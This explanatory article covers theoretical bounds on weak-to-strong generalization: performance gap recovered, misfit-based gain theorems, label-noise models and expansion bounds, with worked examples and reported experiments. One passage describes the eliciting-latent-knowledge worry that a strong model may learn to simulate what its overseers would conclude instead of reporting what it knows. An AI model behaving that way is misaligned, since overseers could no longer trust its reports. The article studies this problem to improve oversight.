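# How Supervisor Errors Enter Theoretical Bounds on Weak-to-Strong Generalization

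## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model learns a task only from a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Some of those labels are wrong, and the training data doesn't show which ones. Interest in the effect comes largely from AI safety. Developers train today's language models partly on human judgments of their outputs, and those judgments become unreliable when people can no longer check the outputs, as with a million lines of complex code. Using a weak model to supervise a strong one is a small, measurable stand-in for that situation.

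Several theories give an upper bound on the strong model's error. When that bound is below the weak model's error, they guarantee an improvement of at least the difference. Two weak models with the same error rate can produce strong models that perform very differently, so the error rate alone does not determine the size of the improvement.

### The procedure and its first results

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) set the pattern for this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For language tasks, they split a labelled dataset in half, keeping related items, such as two questions about one passage, on the same side. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on the true labels of one half, then used it to generate pseudolabels for the other half. They used unseen inputs because a supervisor can partly memorize the answers it trained on, so its labels for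 those examples would overstate its accuracy. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the second half using only the pseudolabels, and also used pseudolabels to decide when to stop training. For comparison, they fine-tuned the large model on true labels.

All the language models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, so "GPT-2-level" means a small member of that family, not GPT-2 itself. On 22 language datasets recast as yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 trained on a GPT-2-level supervisor's labels typically closed about half the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached with true labels. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels, raised that to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed and depended heavily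 on the supervisor's size. Results were weakest in reward modelling, where the model must predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, and students usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

Those percentages are values of a measure that Burns and colleagues call performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − supervisor accuracy)

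A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well with pseudolabels as it would have with true labels. In one of the team's image experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that classified 56.6% of test photographs correctly. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a network trained on images without class labels. The student's accuracy was 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones. It recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with true labels, a PGR of 41.5%.

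A less accurate student can have a higher PGR. When Burns and colleagues used a less capable version of DINO as the student, accuracy fell to 60.7% but PGR rose to 57.8%, because the student would have reached only 63.7% with true labels.

Later work has achieved much higher PGR in some settings. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open-weight Qwen models on a chat preference task. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude-based AI agents then spent five days developing their own methods and reached 0.97. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so the true labels influenced their search even though the agents never saw them. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but a trial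 on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 produced no statistically significant improvement. A high PGR for one pair of models is weak evidence about the PGR of another pair, which is one reason a theory would be useful.

### Error, gain and three benchmarks

Let f be the target (the true function), g the supervisor and s the trained student. When the outputs are numbers, theorists usually work with squared loss. The supervisor's error is then E[(g(x) − f(x))²] and the student's is E[(s(x) − f(x))²], where E is the average over inputs x. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) both measure error this way. The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's error, so it is positive when the student has the smaller error.

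For classification, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, define error as the probability that a model's label differs from the true label on a random input. With only two classes, each disagreement between student and supervisor is either a correction or a new mistake, so the gain is the share of inputs the student corrects minus the share it newly gets wrong. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20 inputs in 100, and the student disagrees with it on 15, correcting 12 mistakes and making 3 new ones. The student's error is 11%, and the gain is 9 points. With more than two classes, a disagreement can be neither a correction nor a new mistake, because the student can replace one wrong label with another.

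A positive gain is only one meaning of success. With several supervisors, the student can be compared with at least three benchmarks: the pseudolabels it trained on, the best single supervisor, and the same student trained on true labels. Li and Cai show that meeting one benchmark does not imply meeting another. Suppose two supervisors have squared errors of 4 and 10, the average of their outputs has an error of 6, and the student would have an error of 1 if trained on true labels. If the student trains on the average and ends up with an error of 5, it does better than its pseudolabels, worse than the better supervisor, and much worse than it would have done with true labels.

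The opposite pattern is also possible. If the two supervisors err by equal and opposite amounts, their average is exactly right. A student trained on that average still has an error of 1 because it cannot fit the target perfectly. It matches a student trained on true labels, and it beats both supervisors if each has an error above 1, but its gain is negative because its pseudolabels had no error.

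Experimenters often call the student trained on true labels the "ceiling". The name is accurate for a student that finds the best least-squares fit within a fixed linear class, because no other labels can give it a lower error. Other learners can do better with wrong labels. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that halves every label it receives. If the target is 1, true labels lead it to 0.5, while a supervisor that wrongly outputs 2 leads it to exactly 1, because the supervisor's error cancels the student's bias. Such cases are special, but they mean that a PGR above 1 is not by itself a sign of a bug.

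Most of the theory concerns the strong model's gain over a single supervisor, where comparing it with the supervisor is the same as comparing it with the pseudolabels. This is the easiest of these standards to prove results about. Someone who already has several supervisors would care at least as much about whether the strong model beats the best of them, since using that supervisor directly takes no extra work.

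### The structure of a supervisor's errors

What the student learns depends less on the supervisor's error rate than on the structure of the errors: where they fall, whether they are systematic, and whether the student can represent them.

Lang and colleagues give an example of the first of these. Their supervisor is a crude rule for judging reviews. It labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise abstains. Its mistakes are concentrated in texts such as "an incredible waste of money", where the trigger word leads to the wrong label.

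A supervisor's mistake is systematic if it would remain after the supervisor was retrained on a different sample of the same size. Such a mistake may occur because the supervisor lacks a feature that the task needs. Other mistakes come from accidents of the sample, and retraining would move them to other inputs. A student trained on one supervisor's pseudolabels cannot tell the two kinds apart, because it sees both only as labels. The distinction starts to matter when several supervisors are combined, because the mistakes that are not systematic can average out.

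Whether a student outperforms its supervisors can depend on which of their errors it can represent. In a small calculation by Li and Cai, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5, made up of a component of size 4 and a component of size 1. The student is a least-squares learner that would have an error of 2 even with true labels. If the student can represent only the small component, it inherits only that one, for a total error of 2 + 1 = 3. If the two components are swapped, the student inherits the large one instead, and its total error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisors' even though their average error is 5 in both cases.

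### Why random label noise is a poor model

A large literature already covers learning from wrong labels. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes the usual models of label noise. Symmetric noise flips each label at random with a fixed probability. Class-conditional noise lets that probability depend on the true class. Cats may be mislabeled as dogs more often than as trucks, for example, but the probabilities are the same for every cat. Instance-dependent noise lets the probability vary with the input.

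Random label noise does surprisingly little harm. If 20% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, about 80% of the labels in any large group of similar inputs are still correct, so a student that learns the most common label learns the correct one. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) states formally that symmetric noise leaves the best possible classifier unchanged, so a flexible model with enough data can withstand almost any amount of it. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that networks still learned to recognise handwritten digits with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, even when the noise favoured particular wrong classes, as long as the correct label stayed the most likely by a small margin.

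A trained supervisor usually breaks that condition. It is a fixed function of the input, so its chance of error on any given input is either 0 or 1. If it mislabels a review once, it will mislabel that review every time. Lang and colleagues conclude that class-conditional noise does not fit this setting, and that even instance-dependent noise is arguably the wrong description, because no outside process corrupts the labels. Burns and colleagues call their supervisors' errors "instance-dependent", but they agree that such errors are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. A language model that samples its answers at random is a partial exception, because it adds some random noise to its fixed mistakes, and that noise should average out with enough data.

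Research on label noise has been moving away from the assumption that labels are flipped at random. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, devised a statistical test and concluded that the noise in real datasets is unlikely to be class-conditional. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) finds that even small amounts of noise cut accuracy significantly when the noise depends on the features and falls on the examples whose true label is clearest. Weak models probably err more on hard examples than on clear ones, so this result may overstate the damage a typical supervisor does. It still shows that the noise rate is a poor guide to accuracy unless we also know which examples are mislabeled.

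### Learning the truth or learning the supervisor

When a supervisor makes fixed mistakes, a student trained to match its pseudolabels can match most of them in two ways. It can learn the task itself, which agrees with the supervisor wherever the supervisor is right, or it can learn to predict the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. The second fits the training labels better, because training penalizes correct answers wherever the label is wrong.

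The Alignment Research Center (ARC) raised this worry before the experiments, asking how to get a model to report facts that it "knows" but that its overseers cannot see, such as whether someone has tampered with a security camera. ARC named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. *Prizes for ELK proposals* contrasts a "direct translation" of the model's knowledge into human terms with a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the same observations. An overseer who sees only the camera feed would grade both the same.

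Burns and colleagues had reason for optimism because a large pretrained model may already represent the task well, so the pseudolabels only need to draw out an existing ability, not teach it. They also accept that with unlimited data, plain training on pseudolabels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of 0. That assumes a student flexible enough to reproduce the supervisor. For their review rule, Lang and colleagues describe such a student, which classifies reviews only by counting words. It can fit every pseudolabel, including the wrong ones, by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. A linear classifier trained on the same pseudolabels, but on top of a pretrained text representation, did improve on the rule.

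So the training objective alone cannot explain the gain. The supervisor's mistakes must also be harder for the student to learn than the truth, and each theory bases its bound on a different reason why. A bound here is an upper limit on the student's error, proved under stated assumptions and expressed in terms of quantities such as the supervisor's error. A given pair of models may not meet those assumptions, the student's error may be far below the limit, and a gain may occur even where the bound does not guarantee one.

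## Misfit: gain measured by what the student fails to copy

Some of a supervisor's mistakes are hard for a student to learn because no setting of the student's trainable weights reproduces them. The student fits the pseudolabels as closely as it can and still disagrees with some of them. Charikar and colleagues call this remaining disagreement the misfit and prove that, under certain conditions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least that amount. Measuring the misfit requires no true labels, since it compares the student's outputs only with the supervisor's.

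### The theorem and its proof

As before, f is the target, g the supervisor and s the trained student. With squared loss the misfit is E[(s(x) − g(x))²], and the theorem is

E[(s − f)²] ≤ E[(g − f)²] − E[(s − g)²]

or, in words, student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit.

Let V be the set of all functions the student could compute after training. The theorem requires V to be convex, so that any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V. The target f must be realizable, meaning that it is in V. The student must also find the function in V with the smallest average squared disagreement with the supervisor, taken over all inputs and not just a training sample. The theorem places no restrictions on the supervisor.

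Convexity holds under a common training method, in which developers freeze a pretrained network and train only a final linear layer on its features. The average of two linear functions of the same features is another linear function of those features, so V is convex. Fine-tuning the whole network does not guarantee convexity. Realizability is a stronger assumption, because the frozen features must already contain everything the task needs.

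The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. It treats functions as points, and the distance between two functions is the root of their average squared difference. The supervisor g is usually outside V, and training finds the point s in V nearest to it, known as the projection of g onto V. The target f is another point in V. The angle at s between the directions to g and f is at least a right angle. The squared distance from g to f is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from g to s and from s to f, which is the result to be proved.

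In algebra, write g − f as (g − s) + (s − f), square it and take the average:

E[(g − f)²] = E[(g − s)²] + E[(s − f)²] + 2c, where c = E[(g − s)(s − f)]

So the supervisor's error is the misfit plus the student's error plus 2c, and the theorem follows if c is not negative.

Now move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the target, to s + t(f − s). Both s and f are in V, so by convexity this new function is in V too. Its squared disagreement with the supervisor is

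misfit + 2tc + t² × (student error)

The trained student has the smallest disagreement in V, so this expression cannot be less than the misfit. That leaves 2tc + t² × (student error) ≥ 0, and dividing by t gives 2c + t × (student error) ≥ 0. The inequality holds for every t between 0 and 1, however small, so c cannot be negative.

If V is a linear space, as it is when the final layer's weights can take any value, it also contains the functions in the opposite direction, away from the target, which correspond to negative values of t. Dividing by a negative t reverses the inequality, so c cannot be positive either. Then c = 0, and the gain equals the misfit exactly.

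When V is convex but has edges, the gain can exceed the misfit. Suppose a student can output only a constant between 0 and 1, the target is 0, and the supervisor always outputs 2. The student learns to output 1, the closest it can get to 2. Under squared error, the misfit is 1, but the supervisor's error is 4 and the student's is 1, so the gain is 3.

### Two supervisors with the same error

Let u and v be two functions of the input, each of unit size (E[u²] = E[v²] = 1). The student can represent both the target and u, and any combination of the two. It cannot represent v, which is uncorrelated with every function it can represent. If the task is grading essays, u might be +1 for long essays and −1 for short ones, while v depends on some quirk of the supervisor's features that the student's features do not capture.

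Supervisor A errs by u + 2v, so its labels are f + u + 2v. Supervisor B errs by 2u + v. Because u and v are uncorrelated, their squared sizes add, and both supervisors have the same error, 1 + 4 = 5.

A student trained on A's labels can do no better than f + u. It copies the error u and leaves out 2v. A student trained on B's labels ends at f + 2u.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
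| Supervisor's mistake | u + 2v | 2u + v |
| Supervisor error | 5 | 5 |
| Student's mistake | u | 2u |
| Student error | 1 | 4 |
| Misfit | 4 | 1 |
| Gain | 4 | 1 |

The part of the mistake along u is inherited error, and the part along v is filtered error. With a linear class and a realizable target, the student's error equals the inherited error, and the misfit equals the filtered error. The supervisors' errors are equal, but we can pick out A from the misfit without any true labels.

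### Approximate targets and limited data

Few real tasks meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so Charikar and colleagues prove a second version. Let ε be the lowest error that any function in V achieves against the target; it is zero if the target is realizable. Suppose that the student trains on n pseudolabelled examples and that all outputs stay within a fixed range. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples,

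student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^(1/4)) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4))

Here C measures how complex V is, and O(·) means "at most some constant times". The theorem does not give the constants.

The proof applies the original argument to the student's best approximation of the target instead of the target itself. The triangle inequality then extends the result to the real target, which adds the √ε term. The terms in n account for the difference between fitting a sample and fitting the whole distribution of inputs.

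These corrections shrink slowly. Halving the terms in n takes 16 times as many examples, and reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces its term only by a factor of 10. When the misfit is smaller than the corrections, the bound does not guarantee a gain.

### Regression experiments

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. The true features were the 16 outputs of a randomly initialized five-layer network, and each task was a linear function of them. The supervisor's features came from a two-layer network and the student's from an eight-layer network, both trained on ten tasks. For each of 100 new tasks, they fitted a linear layer on the supervisor's features to true labels. They then used the supervisor to label fresh inputs and fitted a linear layer on the student's features to those labels.

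The gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The same was true when the team gave the student the true features, and when it created both sets of features by adding noise to the true network's weights, with less noise for the student. With the true features, the match was nearly guaranteed, because the theorem becomes an equality for a linear class. The other two versions are more informative because the target was only near the student's class. The team also tried passing the linear layer's output through three different nonlinear functions, which makes the class non-convex. The theorem does not cover these cases, but gain still tracked misfit in all three.

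The next tests used real data on molecules. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained for 100 passes over a large collection of molecules. The supervisors were eight two-layer networks of different widths, pretrained for only two passes. On three datasets of chemical properties, each with three train-test splits, gain again rose with misfit. Experiments on grading English learners' essays and scoring French reviews of public services showed largely the same trend.

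The second theorem also suggests a rule for choosing among students trained by different supervisors. Apart from the corrections, each student's error is at most its supervisor's error minus the misfit, so choose the student for which that difference is smallest. These are the results for Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, averaged over the three splits:

| Supervisor's width | Supervisor error − misfit | Student's actual error |
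|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 |

The rule identifies the best and worst students but puts some of the others in the wrong order, though many of those differ by less than the variation between splits. Every student's error exceeds the difference in the middle column by 0.04 to 0.17, so the gain was smaller than the misfit in every row. The original bound therefore does not hold here without its corrections.

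The rule did less well on the other two datasets. On ESOL (solubility in water), it found the best of the eight students but ranked the fourth-best last. On FreeSolv (the energy of dissolving in water), it chose the fourth-best student, whose error was 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best. In both datasets, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was negative for some supervisors. An error can't be negative, so the corrections must have been large.

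Always choosing the widest supervisor would have given the same student on Lipop and ESOL and a slightly better one on FreeSolv. The rule also requires knowing the supervisor's error, and anyone with enough true labels to estimate it could use them to measure each student's error directly. The rule is therefore more useful for testing the theory than for choosing a supervisor.

### From squared loss to classification

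The usual loss for training classifiers is cross-entropy, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the label. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to this case using Bregman divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two outputs are.

A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function ψ, whose graph always curves upwards. Draw the tangent to the graph at y. The divergence D(x, y) is the height of the graph above that tangent at x:

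D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

Choosing ψ(x) = x² gives (x − y)², the squared loss. Choosing ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The Pythagorean inequality holds for every divergence in the family when the student projects the supervisor onto a closed convex set. For a realizable target, and under a mild technical condition, it gives

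D(target, student) ≤ D(target, supervisor) − D(student, supervisor)

with a small extra term if the student only comes close to the best fit. Cross-entropy is KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, which is the same for both models. It cancels when one subtracts the student's error from the supervisor's, so the same inequality bounds the gain in cross-entropy.

The order of the arguments matters here because a Bregman divergence is generally not symmetric. The theorem requires the student to minimize KL(student, supervisor), whereas ordinary training on pseudolabels minimizes KL(supervisor, student). If the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the student assigns it 0.5, the ordinary loss is about 0.64 and the reversed loss about 1.61. Swapping the two probabilities swaps the two losses. The reversed loss therefore pushes the student harder to match the supervisor's confident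 answers and leaves it freer to be confident where the supervisor is unsure. It also requires the supervisor's probabilities to be strictly between 0 and 1, because a hard label of 0 or 1 makes the loss infinite for any student that is less than certain.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved a similar guarantee for the reversed loss. In most of their experimental settings, students trained with reversed losses did better than students trained with standard ones. These results are evidence for the method, but the guarantee still does not cover the standard loss.

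Convexity is harder to satisfy for classifiers than for regression. A logistic classifier computes a linear function of the features and passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The average of two such classifiers is usually not a logistic classifier. If one rises from 0 to 1 near x = 0 and the other near x = 10, their average levels off at one half in between, which a single logistic curve cannot do.

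Mulgund and Pabbaraju solve this by letting the student be a weighted average of k logistic classifiers that all use the same frozen features. As k grows, the set of such averages gets closer to convex, and the inequality holds with an extra error of order 1/√k. With c classes, the extra error is of order √(c/k), so tasks with many classes need many more classifiers. The classifiers' probabilities must also stay away from 0 and 1, which a penalty on large weights can ensure. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, avoid assuming convexity or realizability by averaging over the randomness of training, but their bound has a different residual term.

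In the language experiments, the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 and the students were three larger GPT-2 models, each with k = 100. On three question-answering datasets and one dataset of product reviews, every student had a lower test loss than the supervisor. Larger students had more misfit and a lower loss. On three of the four datasets, accuracy never fell as the student grew, although the theorem guarantees only a lower loss. Accuracy was lower than Burns and colleagues had reported on these datasets, partly because Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained only the final layer, and possibly because the reversed loss is harder to minimize. When AlexNet supervised image models, students with more misfit again had lower loss and higher accuracy, and the DINO student's accuracy exceeded the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues had reported on ImageNet.

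In these experiments, however, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so the guaranteed inequality did not hold as stated. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to unrealizable targets, since even students trained on true labels kept a substantial test loss. When they repeated the comparison with the best such student's predictions in place of the true labels, the gain followed the misfit much more closely. This supports their explanation, but the second comparison measures progress towards that student's predictions rather than towards the true labels.

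### When more misfit means a better student

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives a tempting summary of the result: "the larger the misfit, the larger the improvement." This is true of supervisors A and B, and it fits the GPT-2 results. Burns and colleagues had also found that their confidence term reduced agreement with the supervisor and raised accuracy. Charikar and colleagues ask how to obtain supervisors that produce a large misfit.

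Disagreement alone does not show that a student is good, though. If a student of supervisor A outputs f + 11u, it differs from A's labels by 10u − 2v, a squared disagreement of 104, and its own error is 121. The theorem does not apply to this student because the best fit to A's labels was f + u. Only the disagreement that remains after the best fit is informative about the gain.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that for classifiers the gain cannot exceed a constant times the square root of the disagreement between student and supervisor. Their bound also allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by the same amount, so disagreement is necessary for a gain but not sufficient. They see a paradox in the method, since training minimizes the disagreement that any gain requires. The misfit theorem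 resolves much of this paradox, because training cannot remove disagreement that comes from what the student is unable to copy. For supervisor A, that disagreement is the whole 2v.

The more serious problem arises when the target is outside the student's class. Charikar and colleagues reversed their artificial experiment, using the eight-layer network as the supervisor and the two-layer network as the student. The pseudolabels were now nearly correct, so most of what the student failed to copy was correct too. The misfit matched the accuracy the student lost, whereas in the earlier experiment it had matched the accuracy gained.

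The misfit also measured loss without a swap when the team trained the features on much less data, with five tasks of 250 examples each instead of ten of 2,000. The eight-layer network then learned worse features than the two-layer one. A student with more layers is therefore not necessarily the stronger model in the sense the theorem requires.

Li and Cai give exact formulas that cover both directions, for a student that finds the best fit in a linear space:

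student error = inherited error + ε

gain = filtered error − ε

The student cannot produce the part of the target that lies outside its class, so its error always includes ε. It improves on the supervisor only if it filters out more than ε of the supervisor's error. The misfit includes everything in the pseudolabels that lies outside the class, whether true or false, so it is guaranteed to equal the filtered error only when ε is zero.

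Misfit and gain can differ widely if 2v is added to the target in the earlier example. The student cannot represent that part, so ε = 4. A perfect supervisor now has a misfit of 4, the same as supervisor A had before, but the student's error is 4 and the supervisor's is 0, so the gain is −4. Supervisor A, still erring by u + 2v, now has a misfit of 16 and a gain of 0. If it erred by u − 2v instead, the misfit would be 0 and the gain would still be 0.

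A large enough misfit does guarantee a gain in this setting. By Li and Cai's results, the gain equals the misfit minus 2E[f(g − s)], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the subtracted term to at most 2√(ε × misfit). The gain is therefore positive whenever the misfit exceeds 4ε. The perfect supervisor and supervisor A are both worst cases, in which the subtracted term equals this limit. Applying the test requires an estimate of ε, which cannot be obtained from the pseudolabels alone.

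Even when the target is realizable, the supervisor that produces the largest gain may not produce the student with the smallest error. For the original target, a supervisor C that errs by 3u + 4v has an error of 25 and a misfit of 16, so its student's error is 9. C produces four times the gain that A does, but its student has nine times the error of A's student. The gain can be larger because a bad supervisor leaves more room for improvement. Li and Cai show that choosing labels for the largest gain, instead of the smallest student error, can multiply the inherited error by an arbitrarily large factor.

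Misfit alone is enough to compare supervisors with equal error, or different students of the same supervisor, as long as every student can represent the target. When the supervisors' errors differ, the comparison should use the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is 1 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C.

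## Correcting wrong labels and covering missing ones through similar examples

In the misfit theorem, the gain comes from mistakes that the student cannot represent. Lang and colleagues attribute it instead to the way a student treats similar inputs. If a student gives similar inputs the same answer, it can copy a wrong pseudolabel only by also getting similar, correctly labelled inputs wrong, which worsens its fit to the training labels. Such a student can also carry answers over from labelled inputs to similar ones that the supervisor never labelled. Their theorems apply to classification and require neither a convex class of students nor a realizable target.

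### Neighbours, robustness and expansion

The supervisor may be a single model or a combination, such as a majority vote of several rules, and it may leave some inputs unlabelled. An input is covered if the supervisor labels it, and coverage is the share of all inputs that are covered. Lang and colleagues analyse each true class separately, for instance all the negative reviews. They sort the examples in that class into three sets: covered with the correct label, covered with a wrong label, and uncovered.

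Each example x has a neighbourhood, a set of examples that count as similar to it. For text, the neighbourhood could contain every fluent paraphrase of x, or every input whose representation inside a pretrained network is close to that of x. The definition only has to be symmetric, meaning that x is a neighbour of x′ whenever x′ is a neighbour of x. A student is robust at x if it gives all of x's neighbours the same answer it gives x.

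One of the paper's examples is a review that calls watching a film "an incredible burden". The supervisor is again the rule that looks for "incredible" or "horrible", so it wrongly labels this review positive. If a paraphrase drops the word, the rule abstains. If a paraphrase says "a horrible burden", the rule correctly labels it negative. A student that treats all three versions alike has to contradict either the first label or the last. If more of the paraphrases have correct labels than wrong ones, calling them all negative fits the pseudolabels better. The student then corrects the wrong label and also gets the unlabelled version right.

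Expansion measures whether there are enough neighbours for this to work. Take two sets of examples, A and B. B expands into A with parameters c and q if every subset U that makes up more than a share q of B satisfies

share of A with a neighbour in U > c × (share of B that is in U)

If c is 0.5, for example, any subset containing 60% of B has neighbours in more than 30% of A. The value of c cannot exceed 1, because all of B together can have neighbours in at most all of A. The threshold q exempts small subsets. The theorems require expansion only for subsets that a student in the chosen class could produce, such as the correctly labelled examples on which some student is both right and robust.

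### A bound for wrong labels

As before, f is the target, g the supervisor and s the student. The following quantities all refer to the covered examples of one true class:

- err(s, f) is the share that the student gets wrong.
- err(s, g) is the share on which the student disagrees with the pseudolabel.
- α is the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half.
- ρ is the share at which the student is not robust.
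- c and q describe how the correctly labelled examples expand into the wrongly labelled ones.

The theorem on pseudolabel correction (Theorem 4.1 in the paper) is

err(s, f) ≤ err(s, g) + α(1 − 1.5c) + ρ × 2α/(1 − 2α)

It requires that the threshold q is below 0.75(1 − 2α) and that the student disagrees with the supervisor, or is not robust, on at most a fraction (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the examples.

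For a student that is robust everywhere, the bound follows from counting. With two classes, the disagreements consist of corrections and new mistakes, so

gain = corrections − new mistakes = 2 × corrections − disagreements

Anyone can count the disagreements without true labels, so all that is missing is a lower limit on the corrections.

Expansion supplies that limit. Suppose the student gets a share p of the correctly labelled examples right. Then at least a share cp of the wrongly labelled examples are neighbours of those examples. A robust student gives these neighbours the same answer, which is right because they all belong to the same class. It therefore corrects at least a share cp of the supervisor's mistakes, and the gain is at least 2cpα − err(s, g). The condition on disagreement ensures that p is at least three quarters, so 2cp is at least 1.5c, the factor in the theorem. With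 more than two classes, the equation for the gain becomes a lower limit, and the argument still works.

So the theorem guarantees that a robust student improves on its supervisor whenever the two disagree on less than a fraction 1.5cα of the examples. If c is 0, the bound is err(s, g) + α, which holds for any student and so guarantees no improvement, though the student may still improve. The expansion c can be 0 when the supervisor's mistakes form a cluster with no correctly labelled neighbours.

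More disagreement between the student and the supervisor weakens this bound, whereas under the misfit theorem it meant a larger gain. That theorem assumes the student fits the supervisor as closely as possible, and counts only the disagreement that remains. Here the student need not be the best fit. Expansion sets a minimum number of corrections, and any disagreement beyond that number may be harmful.

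The formula's conditions exclude a student that copies every pseudolabel. Such a student would have a disagreement of 0, so the first two terms would add up to less than α, but its error would be exactly α. It fails the conditions because, to copy the wrong labels as well as the right ones, it would have to give different answers to neighbours too often to stay within the limit on disagreement and non-robustness.

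### A bound for missing labels

Lang and colleagues call it coverage expansion when a student does well on inputs that the supervisor left unlabelled. Their bound for this case, Theorem 4.2, assumes that the uncovered examples of a class expand into both covered sets, the correctly labelled and the wrongly labelled. With ρ now the share of uncovered examples at which the student is not robust, the student's error on the uncovered examples is at most

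max(q, (err(s, g) − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))) + ρ × (1 + α/(1 − 2α))

The condition is that err(s, g) + ρ is less than c(1 − q − α). The disagreement err(s, g) is still measured on covered examples, since only those have pseudolabels.

A weaker bound needs only neighbours with correct labels. If a robust student gets a share u of the uncovered examples wrong, it also gets their correctly labelled neighbours wrong. It therefore disagrees with the supervisor on at least a share c(1 − α)u of the covered examples, so u cannot be large if the student agrees closely with the labels. The bound counts all disagreement as possible error, even though a perfect student would also disagree with the supervisor on every wrongly labelled example.

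Neighbours with wrong labels account for that part. The student gets a share 1 − u of the uncovered examples right, and carries those answers over to wrongly labelled neighbours, where they count as disagreements. The total disagreement is therefore at least

c(1 − α)u + cα(1 − u) = cα + c(1 − 2α)u

and solving for u gives the main term of the theorem. Suppose that α is 0.2, c is 1, q is 0, and the student is robust and disagrees with 20% of the labels. The weaker bound allows it an error of 25% on uncovered examples. Theorem 4.2 allows it none, because corrections already explain all of the disagreement.

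### Measuring expansion in film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested both bounds on IMDb film reviews, half positive and half negative. The supervisor chose the label whose trigger word appeared more often and abstained on ties. It covered only 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers.

Checking expansion exactly for every subset is coNP-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known. But expansion can be estimated from a sample if we consider only the subsets that a student could produce. With high probability, the sample overstates the expansion by at most order √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of examples sampled from the set that the subsets expand into, and d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of a collection of subsets. Finding the worst subset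 in the sample is still too hard, so the team approximated it by training the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the covered training reviews. They computed the expansion of the subset that each student produced and kept the smallest value.

A sample may also contain no two reviews that paraphrase each other, even though each review has many possible paraphrases, so the team generated paraphrases to serve as neighbours. A paraphrasing model that could not use either trigger word produced uncovered versions of covered reviews. GPT-4 then rewrote these versions to include the trigger word the original lacked, so that a wrongly labelled review gained a correctly labelled neighbour. A classifier trained on true labels filtered out paraphrases whose sentiment had changed.

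Generating only one neighbour per review makes expansion look smaller than it is, because all the review's other neighbours are missed. Searching only five subsets can miss the worst one, which would make expansion look larger than it is. The procedure is meant to test the theory. It relies on true labels throughout, so nobody could use it where only a supervisor's labels exist.

These are the results for covered reviews. Disagreement and student error are the worst of the five runs.

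| Covered reviews | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Expansion from correct to wrong labels, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

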